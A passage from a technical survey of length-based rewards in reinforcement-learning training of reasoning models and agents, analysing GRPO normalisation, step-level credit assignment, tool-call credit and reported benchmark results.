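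Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, used the same term from the start of training and saw answers collapse to a few tokens. On mathematics, they used GRPO with α = 1. On logic puzzles, the collapse happened even with α = 0.01, but they used REINFORCE++, which scales advantages across a whole batch of questions instead of within each group. Group normalisation can't explain the logic-puzzle result by itself, although scaling by batch could have a similar effect if nearly every attempt in the batch failed.

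Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, blame group normalisation for collapses in their own runs, including one where the length term on wrong answers had a weight of only 0.01. They argue that advantages grow without limit as the lengths in a group converge, but the differences shrink along with the standard deviation, so no advantage in their groups of 16 can exceed √15, or about 3.9. The danger is that a one-token difference can produce as strong a learning signal as a difference of thousands. Their explanation also assumes that the reward for a wrong answer falls with its length, while the reward they print rises. Their run with a plain ungated penalty also collapsed, and that collapse is consistent with group normalisation as the cause.

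### When every attempt succeeds

A multiplicative penalty gives no signal when every attempt fails, since every reward is zero. Proposition 3.2 of Li and colleagues splits the rescaled reward RS, minus its group average, into three parts:

R(S − μ_S) + μ_S(R − μ_R) − σ_RS.

The length difference S − μ_S appears only in the first part, where it is multiplied by R, so it has no effect on a complete failure and its full effect on a complete success.

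If every attempt succeeds, R is always 1 and the last two parts are zero. Dividing by the standard deviation then leaves (S − μ_S)/σ_S, as before. A gated penalty therefore has the same problem as an ungated one, but in groups where every attempt succeeds. *APR* (2026), which proposes a penalty on redundant reasoning, derives the same cancellation.

Arora and Zanette give a simple case. If every answer is right and the penalty spreads the rewards evenly between 1 − α and 1, the mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest answer then has an advantage of

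(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73,

whether α is 0.4 or 0.0004. When they trained with this division, answers shortened quickly and accuracy fell sharply.

A result in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows how abruptly a length term can change the learning signal. With rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's update for a question is the difference between its right and wrong attempts, weighted by the standard deviation of the rewards. In a group of eight, that weight is 0.5 when four attempts succeed, 0.33 when seven do, and 0 when all eight do. If all eight succeed, four at one length and four at another, adding a tiny length term raises the weight from 0 to 0.5, its maximum, and the update contrasts short answers with long ones.

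Rewarding short correct answers is less alarming than rewarding short failures, because the model has shown that it can solve the question in fewer tokens. But as long as lengths differ at all, GRPO keeps pushing just as hard towards the shortest answers, until some become too short to be right. Those failures correct the policy only on the questions where they occur, and by then the model may already be writing less on harder questions too. Lee and colleagues saw one of two runs collapse even though the length term applied only to correct answers.

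### When a correct answer counts against itself

In groups with both right and wrong answers, the gap between their rewards accounts for most of the standard deviation, so α keeps its effect. However, a right answer in these groups can get a negative advantage.

Suppose six of eight attempts earn a reward of 1. A seventh succeeds, but the length penalty cuts its reward to 0.6, and the eighth fails and earns 0. The mean reward is (6 + 0.6 + 0)/8 = 0.825, and the standard deviation is 0.338.

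| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the six short successes | 1 | +0.175 | +0.52 |
| The long success | 0.6 | −0.225 | −0.67 |
| The failure | 0 | −0.825 | −2.44 |

Training makes the long, correct answer less likely. That may be harmless for this question alone, because shorter solutions exist and training discourages the wrong answer almost four times as strongly. But if the correct answer was long because the model checked its result, training discourages checking on other questions too.

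An attempt has a positive advantage only if its reward is above the average of the other attempts. Here the other seven average 6/7, so the long success has a negative advantage if its length penalty is more than 1/7 (about 0.143). If only one other attempt had succeeded, the average would be 1/7 and the penalty could be as high as 6/7 (about 0.857) before the advantage became negative. A length penalty is therefore most likely to discourage long successes on easy questions, where nearly every attempt succeeds.

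Giving short answers a bonus instead of penalizing long ones still leaves the long success with a negative advantage. With LASER's bonus of 0.5, the six short successes score 1.5 each. The long one keeps its full reward of 1, which is below the other seven attempts' average of 1.29.

*SmartThinker* (2026) sets α separately for each group so that no success falls below the mean. In its formula, length scores are zero or negative for successes and zero for failures, and α can be at most

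(share of attempts that fail) / (average length score − lowest length score).

If the long success in the example has a length score of −1 and the rest have 0, the limit is (1/8)/(7/8) = 1/7, or about 0.143, as before. When no attempt fails, the limit is zero. The rule protects every success, but it also removes the length signal from the questions that are easiest for the model, where padding is most clearly wasteful.

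Li and colleagues accept a weaker guarantee because, they argue, when nearly every attempt succeeds, some correct answers must get negative advantages however small α is. This is strictly true only when every attempt succeeds, since with even one failure, a small enough penalty gives no correct answer a negative advantage. They choose the largest α that, in nearly every group during a short trial, keeps a correct answer of the group's average length from getting a negative advantage.

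For example, suppose six successes have 2,000 tokens each, a seventh has 6,000, and a failure has 4,000. With α = 0.33, each short success earns 0.81, the long one earns 0.58, and the average reward across all eight is 0.68. The long success falls below that average, though a success of average length (2,750 tokens) would earn 0.75 and stay above it.

### Dilution and difficulty

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, describe two more faults. They study a common gated reward that gives a success 1 − cℓ, where c is a small cost per token, and a failure 0. If a share ρ of the attempts succeed and the successes have an average length of L, a success of length ℓ has the following advantage before any division by the standard deviation:

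(1 − ρ) − c × (ℓ − ρL).

This formula compares ℓ with ρL, where L is the average length of the other right answers. A sensible measure of waste would compare ℓ with L itself. ρL is lower than L because failures contribute nothing to the average reward, an effect Peng and colleagues call *dilution of the length baseline*.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, one with 3,000 tokens and the other with 5,000, and c is 0.1 per thousand tokens. The average successful length is 4,000 tokens, but the diluted baseline is 1,000. The 3,000-token attempt therefore counts as 2,000 tokens too long, even though it is the shorter of the two. Its advantage is 0.75 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.55, and the longer attempt's is 0.35. Without a length penalty, both would be 0.75.

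The formula only partly supports Peng and colleagues' claim that dilution makes it harder for the model to tell necessary reasoning from redundancy. Dilution takes the same 0.3 from both successes, so the gap between them is still 0.2, the penalty for 2,000 tokens. But it does weaken the incentive to succeed. Dividing by the standard deviation restores nearly all of that incentive, giving the two successes an average advantage of 1.70, compared with 1.73 under ordinary GRPO with no length penalty. Dilution is therefore mainly a problem for methods that leave out the division.

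The other fault, *difficulty-penalty mismatch*, comes from using the same c for every question. At 0.1 per thousand tokens, a correct answer to a hard problem earns only 0.1 if it takes 9,000 tokens, and −0.1 if it takes 11,000, which is less than a wrong answer earns. On an easy question, cutting an answer from 800 tokens to 400 gains just 0.04. Lowering c to protect the hard problem further weakens the incentive on the easy one. In GRPO, the incentive on the easy question may instead be too strong, because if every attempt succeeds, normalisation turns that 0.04 into a full-strength signal.

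The proposed remedy, Dynamic Decoupled Conditional Advantage (DDCA), calculates advantages for correctness and length separately:

total advantage = correctness advantage − β × length advantage.

The correctness advantage is an attempt's task reward minus the average reward of the other attempts. DDCA calculates the length advantage using only the successful attempts. It expresses each length as a number of standard deviations from the average successful length, passes that number through a sigmoid, and subtracts the average sigmoid output of the other successes. It then multiplies the result by ρ, the share of attempts that succeeded. Failed attempts have a length advantage of zero.

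In the example with two successes, each has a correctness advantage of 0.86, and their length advantages are −0.12 and +0.12. With β = 0.2, the totals are 0.88 for the shorter attempt and 0.83 for the longer, so training strongly encourages both, with a slight preference for the shorter. If all eight attempts succeed, four at one length and four at another, the correctness advantages are zero and the totals are +0.05 for the shorter attempts and −0.05 for the longer. Halving β would halve these totals. Designers lose this control when GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

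Multiplying by ρ also limits the damage if answers become too short, because more frequent failures lower ρ and so weaken the pressure to shorten.

### Other ways to control the signal

The most direct way to prevent the cancellation is to leave out the division. Arora and Zanette only subtract the average reward of the other attempts. In their example with evenly spread rewards, this gives the shortest answer an advantage slightly above α/2, so a smaller α produces a weaker push toward short answers. Subtracting the mean would still give the long success in the group of eight a negative advantage.

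*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of models that recommend products, examines a compromise that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. It finds that dividing by the group's own standard deviation is nearly harmless when rewards are 0 or 1 and a group of eight contains both, because this changes the relative weight of questions by a factor of at most 1.51. When rewards are fractional, the same division can make a tiny difference in reward count as much as a large one. Training broke down for one model with a fractional reward, but not for another that also had a length control. The study concludes that this amplification is a worst case, not typical.

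Even without GRPO's division, a length formula can lose the size of length differences if it contains a division of its own. Arora and Zanette's sigmoid divides by the standard deviation of successful lengths. Suppose half the successes on an easy question have 195 tokens and half have 205. With α = 0.2, their rewards are 0.946 and 0.854. On a hard question with successes split evenly between 5,000 and 15,000 tokens, the rewards are the same, so saving 10 tokens raises the reward as much as saving 10,000. Li and colleagues argue that this makes models cut too much on easy questions and too little on hard ones. DDCA uses the same kind of scaling and has the same weakness. So does the min-max term when every attempt succeeds, because the rewards of the shortest and longest answers then differ by α however small the gap in length.

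GR³ divides by the mean length instead. With α = 0.33, the 10-token difference changes the reward by about 0.01 and the 10,000-token difference changes it by 0.19. GRPO would erase this distinction if every attempt succeeded. Li and colleagues remove such groups from training, though their reason is that their rule for protecting a typical success can't hold there unless all the lengths are equal. DAPO also discards groups in which every attempt has the same result, and *APR* adopts DAPO because the penalty's coefficient would otherwise cancel in groups of successes. The drawback is that the model no longer learns about length from questions it always gets right.

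A neutral zone removes the pressure to make trivial cuts. In the method of Yuan and colleagues, every success within a set distance of the shortest one, such as 200 tokens, gets the same length reward. If all the successes fall inside the zone, GRPO learns nothing about length from them. LASER's step works in a similar way. An answer within the limit gains nothing by getting shorter, so the pressure stops once every answer fits. Until then, a step can still create length pressure, because GRPO compares the rewards of sampled answers and doesn't use the slope of the reward. If four successes are within the limit and four are over it, their advantages are +1 and −1 for any size of bonus. This weakens Lee and colleagues' argument that steps are safe because the penalty is flat almost everywhere.

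Designers can also adjust the penalty to the difficulty of the question. LASER-D, a version of LASER, sorts questions into easy, medium and hard by how many attempts succeed, and gives each class its own length limit. It recalculates the limits periodically, for example every 20 training steps, from the lengths of answers to a sample of questions. The sorting is noisy when each question gets few attempts. With eight attempts, six or more successes make a question easy, so a question that the model solves half the time will be classed as easy 14 percent of the time.

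If a designer multiplies the penalty by a difficulty weight before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the weight cancels in groups where every attempt succeeds, just as α does. DDCA avoids this by applying its weight to the advantage, and LASER-D avoids it by changing the length limit.

Two other methods adjust the length reward according to accuracy during training. Yuan and colleagues switch it off whenever a batch's accuracy falls too far below the best so far, for example by more than five percentage points. Lee and colleagues raise its weight in steps of 2 percent while accuracy holds and cut it in steps of 5 percent when accuracy drops. Both can react to a collapse that the formula fails to prevent, although changing the weight has no direct effect in a group where the weight cancels out.

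### Does normalisation explain the effect of tiny discounts?

Ayoub and colleagues found that discounting with 1 − γ of at most 0.0000005 shortened answers to grade-school mathematics questions. At the strongest of these discounts, a correct 500-token answer earns only 0.00025 more reward than a correct 1,000-token answer. In a group of eight answers with one incorrect, this difference changes the advantage by less than 0.001, too little to explain a visible change in length.

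The same discount could have a large effect when every attempt in a group succeeds. If the attempts' lengths have a standard deviation of 200 tokens, their rewards have a standard deviation of 0.0001, and dividing the reward differences by that number produces advantages of ordinary size. All-success groups would be common, since a model that answers 90 percent of questions correctly on average gets all eight attempts right in at least 43 percent of its groups. The amplification also requires every attempt in the group to have the same formatting score, because the reward includes an undiscounted score for correct formatting.

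Ayoub and colleagues report that a lower γ reliably gave shorter answers, but γ should hardly matter if its effect cancels completely. The cancellation could be incomplete because GRPO implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If that constant is 0.0001, a discount of 0.0000005 per token acts at about 50 percent of full strength in this example, and one of 0.0000001 at about 17 percent. If the constant is 0.00000001, both act at more than 99 percent.

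Normalisation is therefore the most likely explanation, but this is an inference. Ayoub and colleagues trained with GRPO in TRL, Hugging Face's software library, and they don't report whether the division was switched on or how large the constant was. Repeating the runs without the division would test the explanation. If it is right, a γ chosen by trial depends on the software as well as the task, and the same value could shorten answers much more in a library with a smaller constant.

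## Credit assignment across many steps

The formulas in the previous section give each attempt one score, and training usually applies that score to every step. Suppose an agent finds a fact in two attempts, one with 10 searches and the other with the same 10 plus 10 that repeat them. If these two attempts make up the group and the length penalty is small, GRPO gives the short attempt an advantage of +1 and the long one −1. All 20 searches in the long attempt get −1, including the 10 that found the fact.

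When a length-based reward applies to a whole attempt, every step gets the same credit, so useful searches are penalized if the attempt also contains repeated ones. Sampling more attempts can correct this. If a short attempt with only the useful searches gets +1 and a long one that adds repeats gets −1, the credit for the useful searches cancels out and only the repeats end up with negative credit. This works only if attempts share steps, and long attempts rarely do. Each search result changes what the agent sees next, so two attempts can diverge after the first query. A length penalty then discourages useful and useless steps alike, and separating them may take a great many attempts.

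### Credit that fades towards the start

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a simple way to vary credit within an attempt. Moonshot trained Kimi-Researcher, a web-research agent, mainly with REINFORCE, which predates GRPO and strengthens each action in proportion to its credit. If a correct attempt has T steps and an outcome reward of r, step i gets r × γ^(T−i). The last step gets full credit, and each earlier step gets γ times the credit of the one after it. The decay applies only to correct attempts, so the agent gains nothing extra by failing quickly.

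The table shows the credit in two successes with r = 1 and γ = 0.95.

| Credit | 10-step success | 20-step success |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Last step | 1 | 1 |
| Average per step | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Sum over all steps | 8.0 | 12.8 |

Moonshot AI says the rule encourages shorter exploration because a short success earns more for its first actions. However, the longer success earns more credit in total, so if training adds up the credit, the 20-step success has 1.6 times as much influence on the model as the 10-step one.

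The larger sum doesn't make the agent prefer long attempts, because actions compete only with other actions in the same situation. Suppose the agent has enough evidence and can either answer or search once more. Answering gets a credit of 1, while searching gets 0.95 because another step follows it. Training strengthens both, but answering more, so answering becomes more likely over many attempts. The extra steps in a long attempt add to its sum, but they happen in situations that the short attempt never reaches. On average, the rule therefore works much like discounting the final reward, with the same weakness when γ is too low.

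A single batch may contain the extra search but not the immediate answer, in which case training makes the search more likely. Subtracting a baseline reduces this noise, but the choice of baseline matters. The average credit over all 30 steps in the table is 0.70. Subtracting it from every step gives the short success a total of +1.1 and the long one −1.1, as a designer would want. But the first 2 steps of the short success and the first 12 of the long one now have negative credit, so training discourages those steps even though both attempts were correct.

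Comparing steps at the same position avoids this for the short success. The short success's first step gets +0.13 and the long one's gets −0.13, and the signs stay the same through step 10. Steps 11 to 20 get zero because no other attempt has steps at those positions. Dividing each attempt's sum by its length also favours the short success, by 0.80 to 0.64, without a baseline.

With any of these choices, the decay depends only on a step's position. In the 20-step success, a decisive first search gets 0.38, while a pointless search just before the answer gets 0.95. In a 50-step success, the first step gets only 0.08. Moonshot AI doesn't report a value for γ or a comparison with and without the rule, so the size of the rule's effect is unknown. The rule evidently didn't prevent long research, since the finished agent averaged 23 reasoning steps per task.

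### How averaging the loss affects length

Training can favour some lengths even when the reward doesn't depend on length, because of how it combines the learning signals from individual tokens. The original GRPO averages over the tokens in each attempt, then over the attempts. Many systems for training agents instead average over all the tokens at once. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes the code of four such systems.

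Suppose a group contains a short success, a long success, a short failure and a long failure. The short attempts have 500 tokens each and the long ones have 2,000. The advantage is +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. The table shows the size of the credit, which has the same sign as the advantage.

| Averaging | Per token, 500-token attempt | Per token, 2,000-token attempt | Whole 500-token attempt | Whole 2,000-token attempt |
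|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | 0.0005 | 0.000125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Per token | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

With averaging per attempt, the penalty on each token of a wrong answer shrinks as the answer gets longer. Each token gets −0.0005 in a 500-token wrong answer, but only −0.000125 in a 2,000-token one. In a right answer, each token gets four times as much positive credit at 500 tokens as at 2,000. Training therefore tends to lengthen wrong answers and shorten right ones. The analysis behind Dr. GRPO, a 2025 revision of GRPO, identified this bias. Dr. GRPO divides each attempt's total by the same constant instead of by the attempt's length, and also omits the division by the standard deviation.

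Averaging the loss per token removes the incentive to pad a failure, but it gives long attempts more influence. If a group has one success of 500 tokens and one failure of 2,000, 80 percent of the tokens carry negative credit, so most of the update makes the model's own text less likely.

### When tool calls get negative credit

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* links this imbalance to a decline in agents' performance during training. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, learned to solve math problems with Python code through a multi-turn form of GRPO with no length penalty. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 38.95 percent after 200 training steps and fell to 26.64 percent after 500, below the 35 percent of a reference model without tools.

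The agent kept using code. The share of attempts with at least one tool call averaged 68 percent in the first 200 training steps and 72 percent after that. But the share of calls that ran successfully fell from 69 to 48 percent.

The study's derivation starts from how this form of GRPO calculates advantages. It counts an attempt's reward once for every turn when it works out the group's average and standard deviation. Positive and negative advantages therefore balance across turns, but they needn't balance across the tokens that make up tool calls. Let C be the sum of the advantages of all tool-call tokens in a group, divided by N, the number of tokens the model generated. If the group contains both right and wrong attempts, Proposition 3.1 gives

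C = (M × σ / N) × (m₊ − m₋),

where M is the number of turns, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and m₊ and m₋ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in right and wrong attempts. The first factor is always positive. Tool calls therefore have negative total credit whenever wrong attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn, even if most attempts are right.

Suppose a successful run takes 2 turns and uses 60 tool-call tokens, while a failed run takes 4 turns and uses 200. Their advantages are +1.41 and −0.71, so the total credit for tool-call tokens is 60 × 1.41 − 200 × 0.71, or about −57. If the failed run had used 30 tool-call tokens per turn, like the successful one, the total would be zero.

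The averaging method can then change the sign of the average credit for tool calls. Suppose the success has 200 tokens and the failure has 1,000, so tool calls make up 30 percent of the success and 20 percent of the failure. If each attempt counts equally, the average credit is (0.30 × 1.41 − 0.20 × 0.71)/2, or about +0.14. If each token counts equally, it is (60 × 1.41 − 200 × 0.71)/1,200, or about −0.05.

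The study made the same comparison for all 500 training batches. Switching from per-attempt to per-token averaging turned total tool credit from positive to negative in 368 batches (73.6 percent) and from negative to positive in five. Total tool credit was negative in 80.8 percent of batches with per-token averaging, compared with 8.2 percent with per-attempt averaging.

These figures come from recalculating the credit on batches from a single run that used averaging per token, so they don't show that an agent trained with the other kind of averaging would have kept its accuracy. The share of attempts with a tool call rose slightly despite the negative total credit. The negative credit more plausibly damaged the quality of the calls. When training repeatedly lowers the probability of the code a model tends to write, some of that probability moves to code it rarely writes, which may be less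 likely to run.

Failed calls also make the imbalance worse. The final model made another call on the next turn after 11.9 percent of first calls that ran and 89.4 percent of first calls that failed. Each retry adds tool-call tokens, and a retry that works still gets negative credit if the final answer is wrong. Wrong and right attempts both averaged 1.13 calls in the first 200 training steps, but afterwards wrong attempts averaged 2.03 and right ones 1.16. It is hard to tell whether negative tool credit is a cause or a symptom of broken code, because broken code would lengthen wrong attempts and turn tool credit negative even if something else had broken the code.

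The proposed remedy, Transition-Aware Credit Assignment (TACA), keeps averaging per token and adds three components:

- *Advantage Projection* looks at the average advantage of all the tool-call tokens for a question. If it is negative, the method adds the same amount to each token to bring the average up to zero. In the example, it adds about 0.22, which changes the success's tool-call advantage from 1.41 to 1.63 and the failure's from −0.71 to −0.49.
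- *Decision Contrast* compares the average reward of attempts that used a tool with that of attempts that answered directly. It then adjusts the credit of the tokens that begin a tool call or a direct answer.
- *Supervised Replay* trains the model to reproduce tool calls from earlier attempts that ended correctly.

TACA improved results on every model and task in the comparison.

| Task | Model | Multi-turn GRPO | TACA |
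|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of six tests | Llama-3.2-1B | 13.61 | 15.17 |
| Mathematics, average of six tests | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.63 | 33.24 |
| Mathematics, average of six tests | Qwen2.5-3B | 39.90 | 43.51 |
| Mathematics, average of six tests | Qwen2.5-7B | 42.59 | 45.97 |
| Programming (TACO), unit-test score | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.98 | 53.70 |
| Online shopping (WebShop), success rate | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56.8 | 67.2 |

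Removing any one component lowered the 1.5B model's mathematics average by about three points, so correcting negative credit accounts for only part of the gain. Dr. GRPO scored 29.04 on the same tests, barely above multi-turn GRPO, but this is a weak test of the averaging explanation because dividing by a constant still gives long attempts more influence. The runs also used a single random seed, so the variation between runs is unknown.

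TACA adds little computation to training. Two of its components only do arithmetic on rewards that training has already collected, and the third adds up to 32 stored calls to each batch of 256 attempts. But Advantage Projection raises the credit of pointless and useful calls by exactly the same amount. It protects tool calls in general from the influence of long failures, so a length penalty would still need another way to identify the calls worth removing.

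### Measuring which reasoning steps matter

In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) direct length pressure at reasoning steps that contribute little to the answer. To measure a step's contribution, they have the model answer directly from the reasoning before that step. They then fine-tune a copy of the model to make it less likely to produce the step, and measure how much the copy's confidence in that answer has changed. A large change in either direction gives the step high credit.

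The researchers use this method instead of deleting the step because a model that rewrites the rest of its reasoning can make up for the missing step. The scores seem meaningful, since deleting the lowest-scoring steps from 50 correct solutions generally preserved accuracy better than choosing steps by how much attention the model gave them or how uncertain it was while writing them. However, the measure tracks the answer the model would have given before the step, which may be wrong, so it shows how much a step influences the model's prediction but not whether that influence is good.

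Fine-tuning a separate copy for every step would be far too slow during training. Li, Bai and colleagues therefore score the steps of 1,000 correct solutions in advance, label the top 40 percent as important, and train a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the labels. Training then uses Arora and Zanette's length penalty on whole attempts and subtracts the average reward of the other attempts. In correct attempts, it adjusts the resulting advantage for each step:

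| Advantage of the correct attempt | Important steps | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Unchanged | Multiplied by 0.7 (1.5B model) or 0.5 (7B model) |
| Negative | Set to zero | Unchanged |

In the previous section's group of eight attempts, the long successful attempt scored 0.257 below the average of the others. A penalty on the whole attempt would assign −0.257 to every step, whereas step credit assigns zero to the important steps and −0.257 only to the rest.

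The researchers tested the method on two reasoning models and six sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.5 | 7,754 | 69.4 | 6,557 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty | 62.2 | 4,046 | 73.7 | 4,233 |
| With step credit | 62.9 | 3,319 | 73.9 | 2,491 |

The 7B model used 41 percent fewer tokens with step credit than with the penalty on whole attempts, and its average accuracy was nearly the same. With step credit, accuracy was 3.4 points higher on AIME 2025 but 2.2 points lower on AIME 2024 and 1.9 points lower on MATH500. Token counts also depend on how strong each method's penalty is, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of step credit.

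Labelling the steps, which happens before training, takes the most computation. If the 1,000 solutions averaged 40 steps each, labelling them would take 40,000 rounds of fine-tuning, and Li, Bai and colleagues repeat the labelling for each model they train. The predictor must then score the steps of correct attempts throughout training. The predictor used with the smaller model has more than twice as many parameters as that model.

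### Predicting how much text remains

A different approach estimates how each token changes the expected length of an answer. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to predict this from sampled answers, without human labels. Each token carries a penalty of 1 − γ, and penalties are discounted by a factor of γ per token, so the value with l tokens remaining is −(1 − γ^l). With γ = 0.997, the value is −0.26 with 100 tokens left and −0.95 with 1,000 left.

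Zhang and colleagues propose using these values as a potential. Each token would earn γ times the new value, minus the old value. A token that cut the expected remainder from 1,000 tokens to 100 would earn about +0.69, and one that raised it from 100 to 1,000 would earn about −0.69. Training would thus get feedback at the point where an answer starts to run long. But because potential-based rewards cancel out over a whole attempt, encouraging shorter answers would still require a per-token penalty in the objective. The predicted values could then serve as a baseline for that penalty.

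The cancellation also requires the added rewards and the return to use the same discount, but GRPO normally doesn't discount the return. With γ = 0.997 in the added rewards and no discount on the return, the added rewards would encourage the model to write more. If the predictions were accurate from the first token, a 1,000-token answer would receive about 2.0 more reward than a 100-token answer to the same question, which is twice the usual reward for a correct answer. Removing γ from the added rewards while keeping the predictions unchanged would restore the cancellation.

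Zhang and colleagues haven't trained a model this way, but they have used the predictions to steer an already trained model towards words that lead to shorter answers. On GSM8K's grade-school math problems, steering scored 86.28 percent with an average of 192 tokens, while asking for a short solution and enforcing the limit scored 81.00 percent with 198.

Steering reduced accuracy on harder problems. On AIME 2025, it cut a 30-billion-parameter model's average answer from 6,595 tokens to 5,611, and accuracy fell from 60.00 to 54.17 percent. A version of the same model trained with a length penalty scored 51.25 percent at almost the same length. The predictions therefore contain useful information about length, but they don't measure the value of the extra text. Words such as "wait" and "try" often raise the predicted length, and they can mark the point where a model starts to check its work.

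Steering with a prediction at every token made generation take 4.55 times as long. Skipping tokens where the model was already fairly certain reduced this to 1.9 times. Training should need less extra computation, because the predictor would only process finished answers, not compare possible next words. But the predictions apply to the model that wrote the sample answers, so a frozen predictor would become less accurate as training shortened the answers. Updating the predictor would remove the guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

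### Credit for progress towards the answer

For agents, a turn may be a better unit of credit than a token. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent together with a critic, a model that predicts the final reward at every token. Across 2,048 attempts, differences between turns accounted for a median of 89.5 percent of the variation in the critic's predictions within an attempt. They therefore let credit fade once per turn, so a long query reduces it no more than a short one. If credit faded by 5 percent per token, a 100-token query would leave less than 1 percent of it for the previous turn.

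Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, score each tool call by how much closer it brings the agent to the right answer. After every call, a frozen copy of the original model calculates the probability of the known right answer, given the transcript so far. The method turns this into a gap, which is the average negative log-probability per token of the answer plus 0.1. The credit for a call is then

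log(gap before the call / gap after the call).

Each call earns the natural logarithm of the ratio of the gap before it to the gap after it. Halving the gap therefore earns 0.69, whether it falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.4 to 0.2. A call that reveals nothing new earns zero, and one that widens the gap earns negative credit. Over a whole attempt, the credits add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the first gap to the last, so redundant calls can't raise the total.

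Tao and colleagues give up part of this protection in the version they use for training. A search often returns only a list of links, and the answer becomes more probable when the agent opens one of them. To reward the search as well, the method averages each call's credit with that of the next two calls, giving less weight to the later ones. Suppose three calls take the gap from 4 to 2, leave it at 2, and then take it to 1. Their credits are 0.69, 0 and 0.69 before averaging, but averaging raises the redundant second call's credit to 0.31. The method then adds a share of the final outcome to the credit of the last few calls and combines the result with the usual GRPO advantage.

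On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.2 before training, 30.0 with GRPO and 35.6 with TRACE. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 8.4, 36.4 and 42.6. TRACE also beat GRPO on three tests that use the live web.

The results depended heavily on the settings. With the smaller model, averaging over too many later calls lowered the BrowseComp-Plus score to 28.9, below that of ordinary GRPO. Giving step credit too much weight relative to the final outcome lowered it to 31.1. Tao and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

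TRACE doesn't penalize length, and its attempts lengthened faster than GRPO's early in training. This is probably because GRPO discourages every search in a failed attempt, while TRACE can still reward the searches that found something. A designer who wanted shorter attempts would have to add a length penalty, and could apply it to calls that earned little or no credit.

TRACE adds computation because a frozen model has to score the transcript after every call, up to 60 times per attempt. It also needs a short, known answer. Tao and colleagues warn that the probability of a right answer may be a poor measure of progress when the answer is a code change across several files or an open-ended piece of writing.

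### The value of checks that find nothing

All of these estimators can undervalue a check. When a model verifies an answer, it usually confirms the one it already had, so suppressing that step would hardly change its confidence, and the right answer would be about as probable after the check as before. In a prediction of remaining length, the check is only extra text. In two examples from Li, Bai and colleagues, their trained model saved tokens partly by skipping verification and still reached the right answer.

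Checks are valuable because they occasionally find a mistake. If a check catches an error once in 20 attempts, an estimator that scores each attempt separately may give it zero credit in the other 19. This does little harm without a length penalty, because zero credit doesn't discourage the check and catching the error encourages it. But if low-credit steps are penalized for length, the reward for catching the error once has to outweigh 19 small penalties. If catching the error is worth 1, training still favors the check at a penalty of 0.05 per attempt, which totals 0.95, but not at 0.06, which totals 1.14. A penalty on whole attempts involves the same trade-off between success and length.

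Step-level credit therefore reduces the conflict between brevity and success without removing it. It can protect steps that clearly matter, and the 41 percent saving on the 7B model suggests that this helps a lot. For the remaining steps, the designer still has to decide how much accuracy to risk, but now does so by adjusting the estimator's settings. Li, Bai and colleagues found that labelling a larger share of steps as important raised accuracy and lengthened answers, while labelling a smaller share shortened them.

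The estimator can also become less reliable as training changes the model. Li, Bai and colleagues train their predictor on solutions from the original model, and it rates each step based on that step's text and the text before it. If the model later learns to phrase padding like an important step, the predictor may protect the padding from the length penalty.

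## Experiments on step-by-step reasoning

Most experiments on length-based rewards use mathematics problems, where the model writes out its reasoning and a program checks the final answer. Many start from the versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (the 1.5B and 7B models), open models that learned to reason at length by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1. Researchers then train them on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 competition problems, and test them on sets such as MATH500 and AIME, an American school competition with 30 questions a year.

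Training on these problems usually raises accuracy even when the reward ignores length, so the fairest comparison is with the same training without the length term. On AIME 2024, the 1.5B model scored 30.0 percent before further training. Li and colleagues raised this to 39.6 percent with ordinary GRPO and to 45.2 percent with GR³, their length factor. GR³ gained 15.2 points over the original model, but GRPO gained 9.6 points without a length term.

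### Discounting answers that are already short

Ayoub and colleagues trained four models with GRPO, with and without a discount for each reasoning token. These models don't reason at great length, averaging fewer than 1,300 tokens per answer even on competition problems.

| Model | Test | Accuracy, no discount | Accuracy, discount | Tokens, no discount | Tokens, discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
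| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.06 | 91.07 | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.87 | 81.07 | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.80 | 64.55 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.48 | 24.75 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.00 | 61.00 | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.00 | 19.33 | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.46 | 29.85 | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.91 | 35.67 | 1,060 | 708 |
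| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.00 | 59.50 | 737 | 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.00 | 10.67 | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.21 | 27.43 | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.13 | 34.76 | 798 | 684 |

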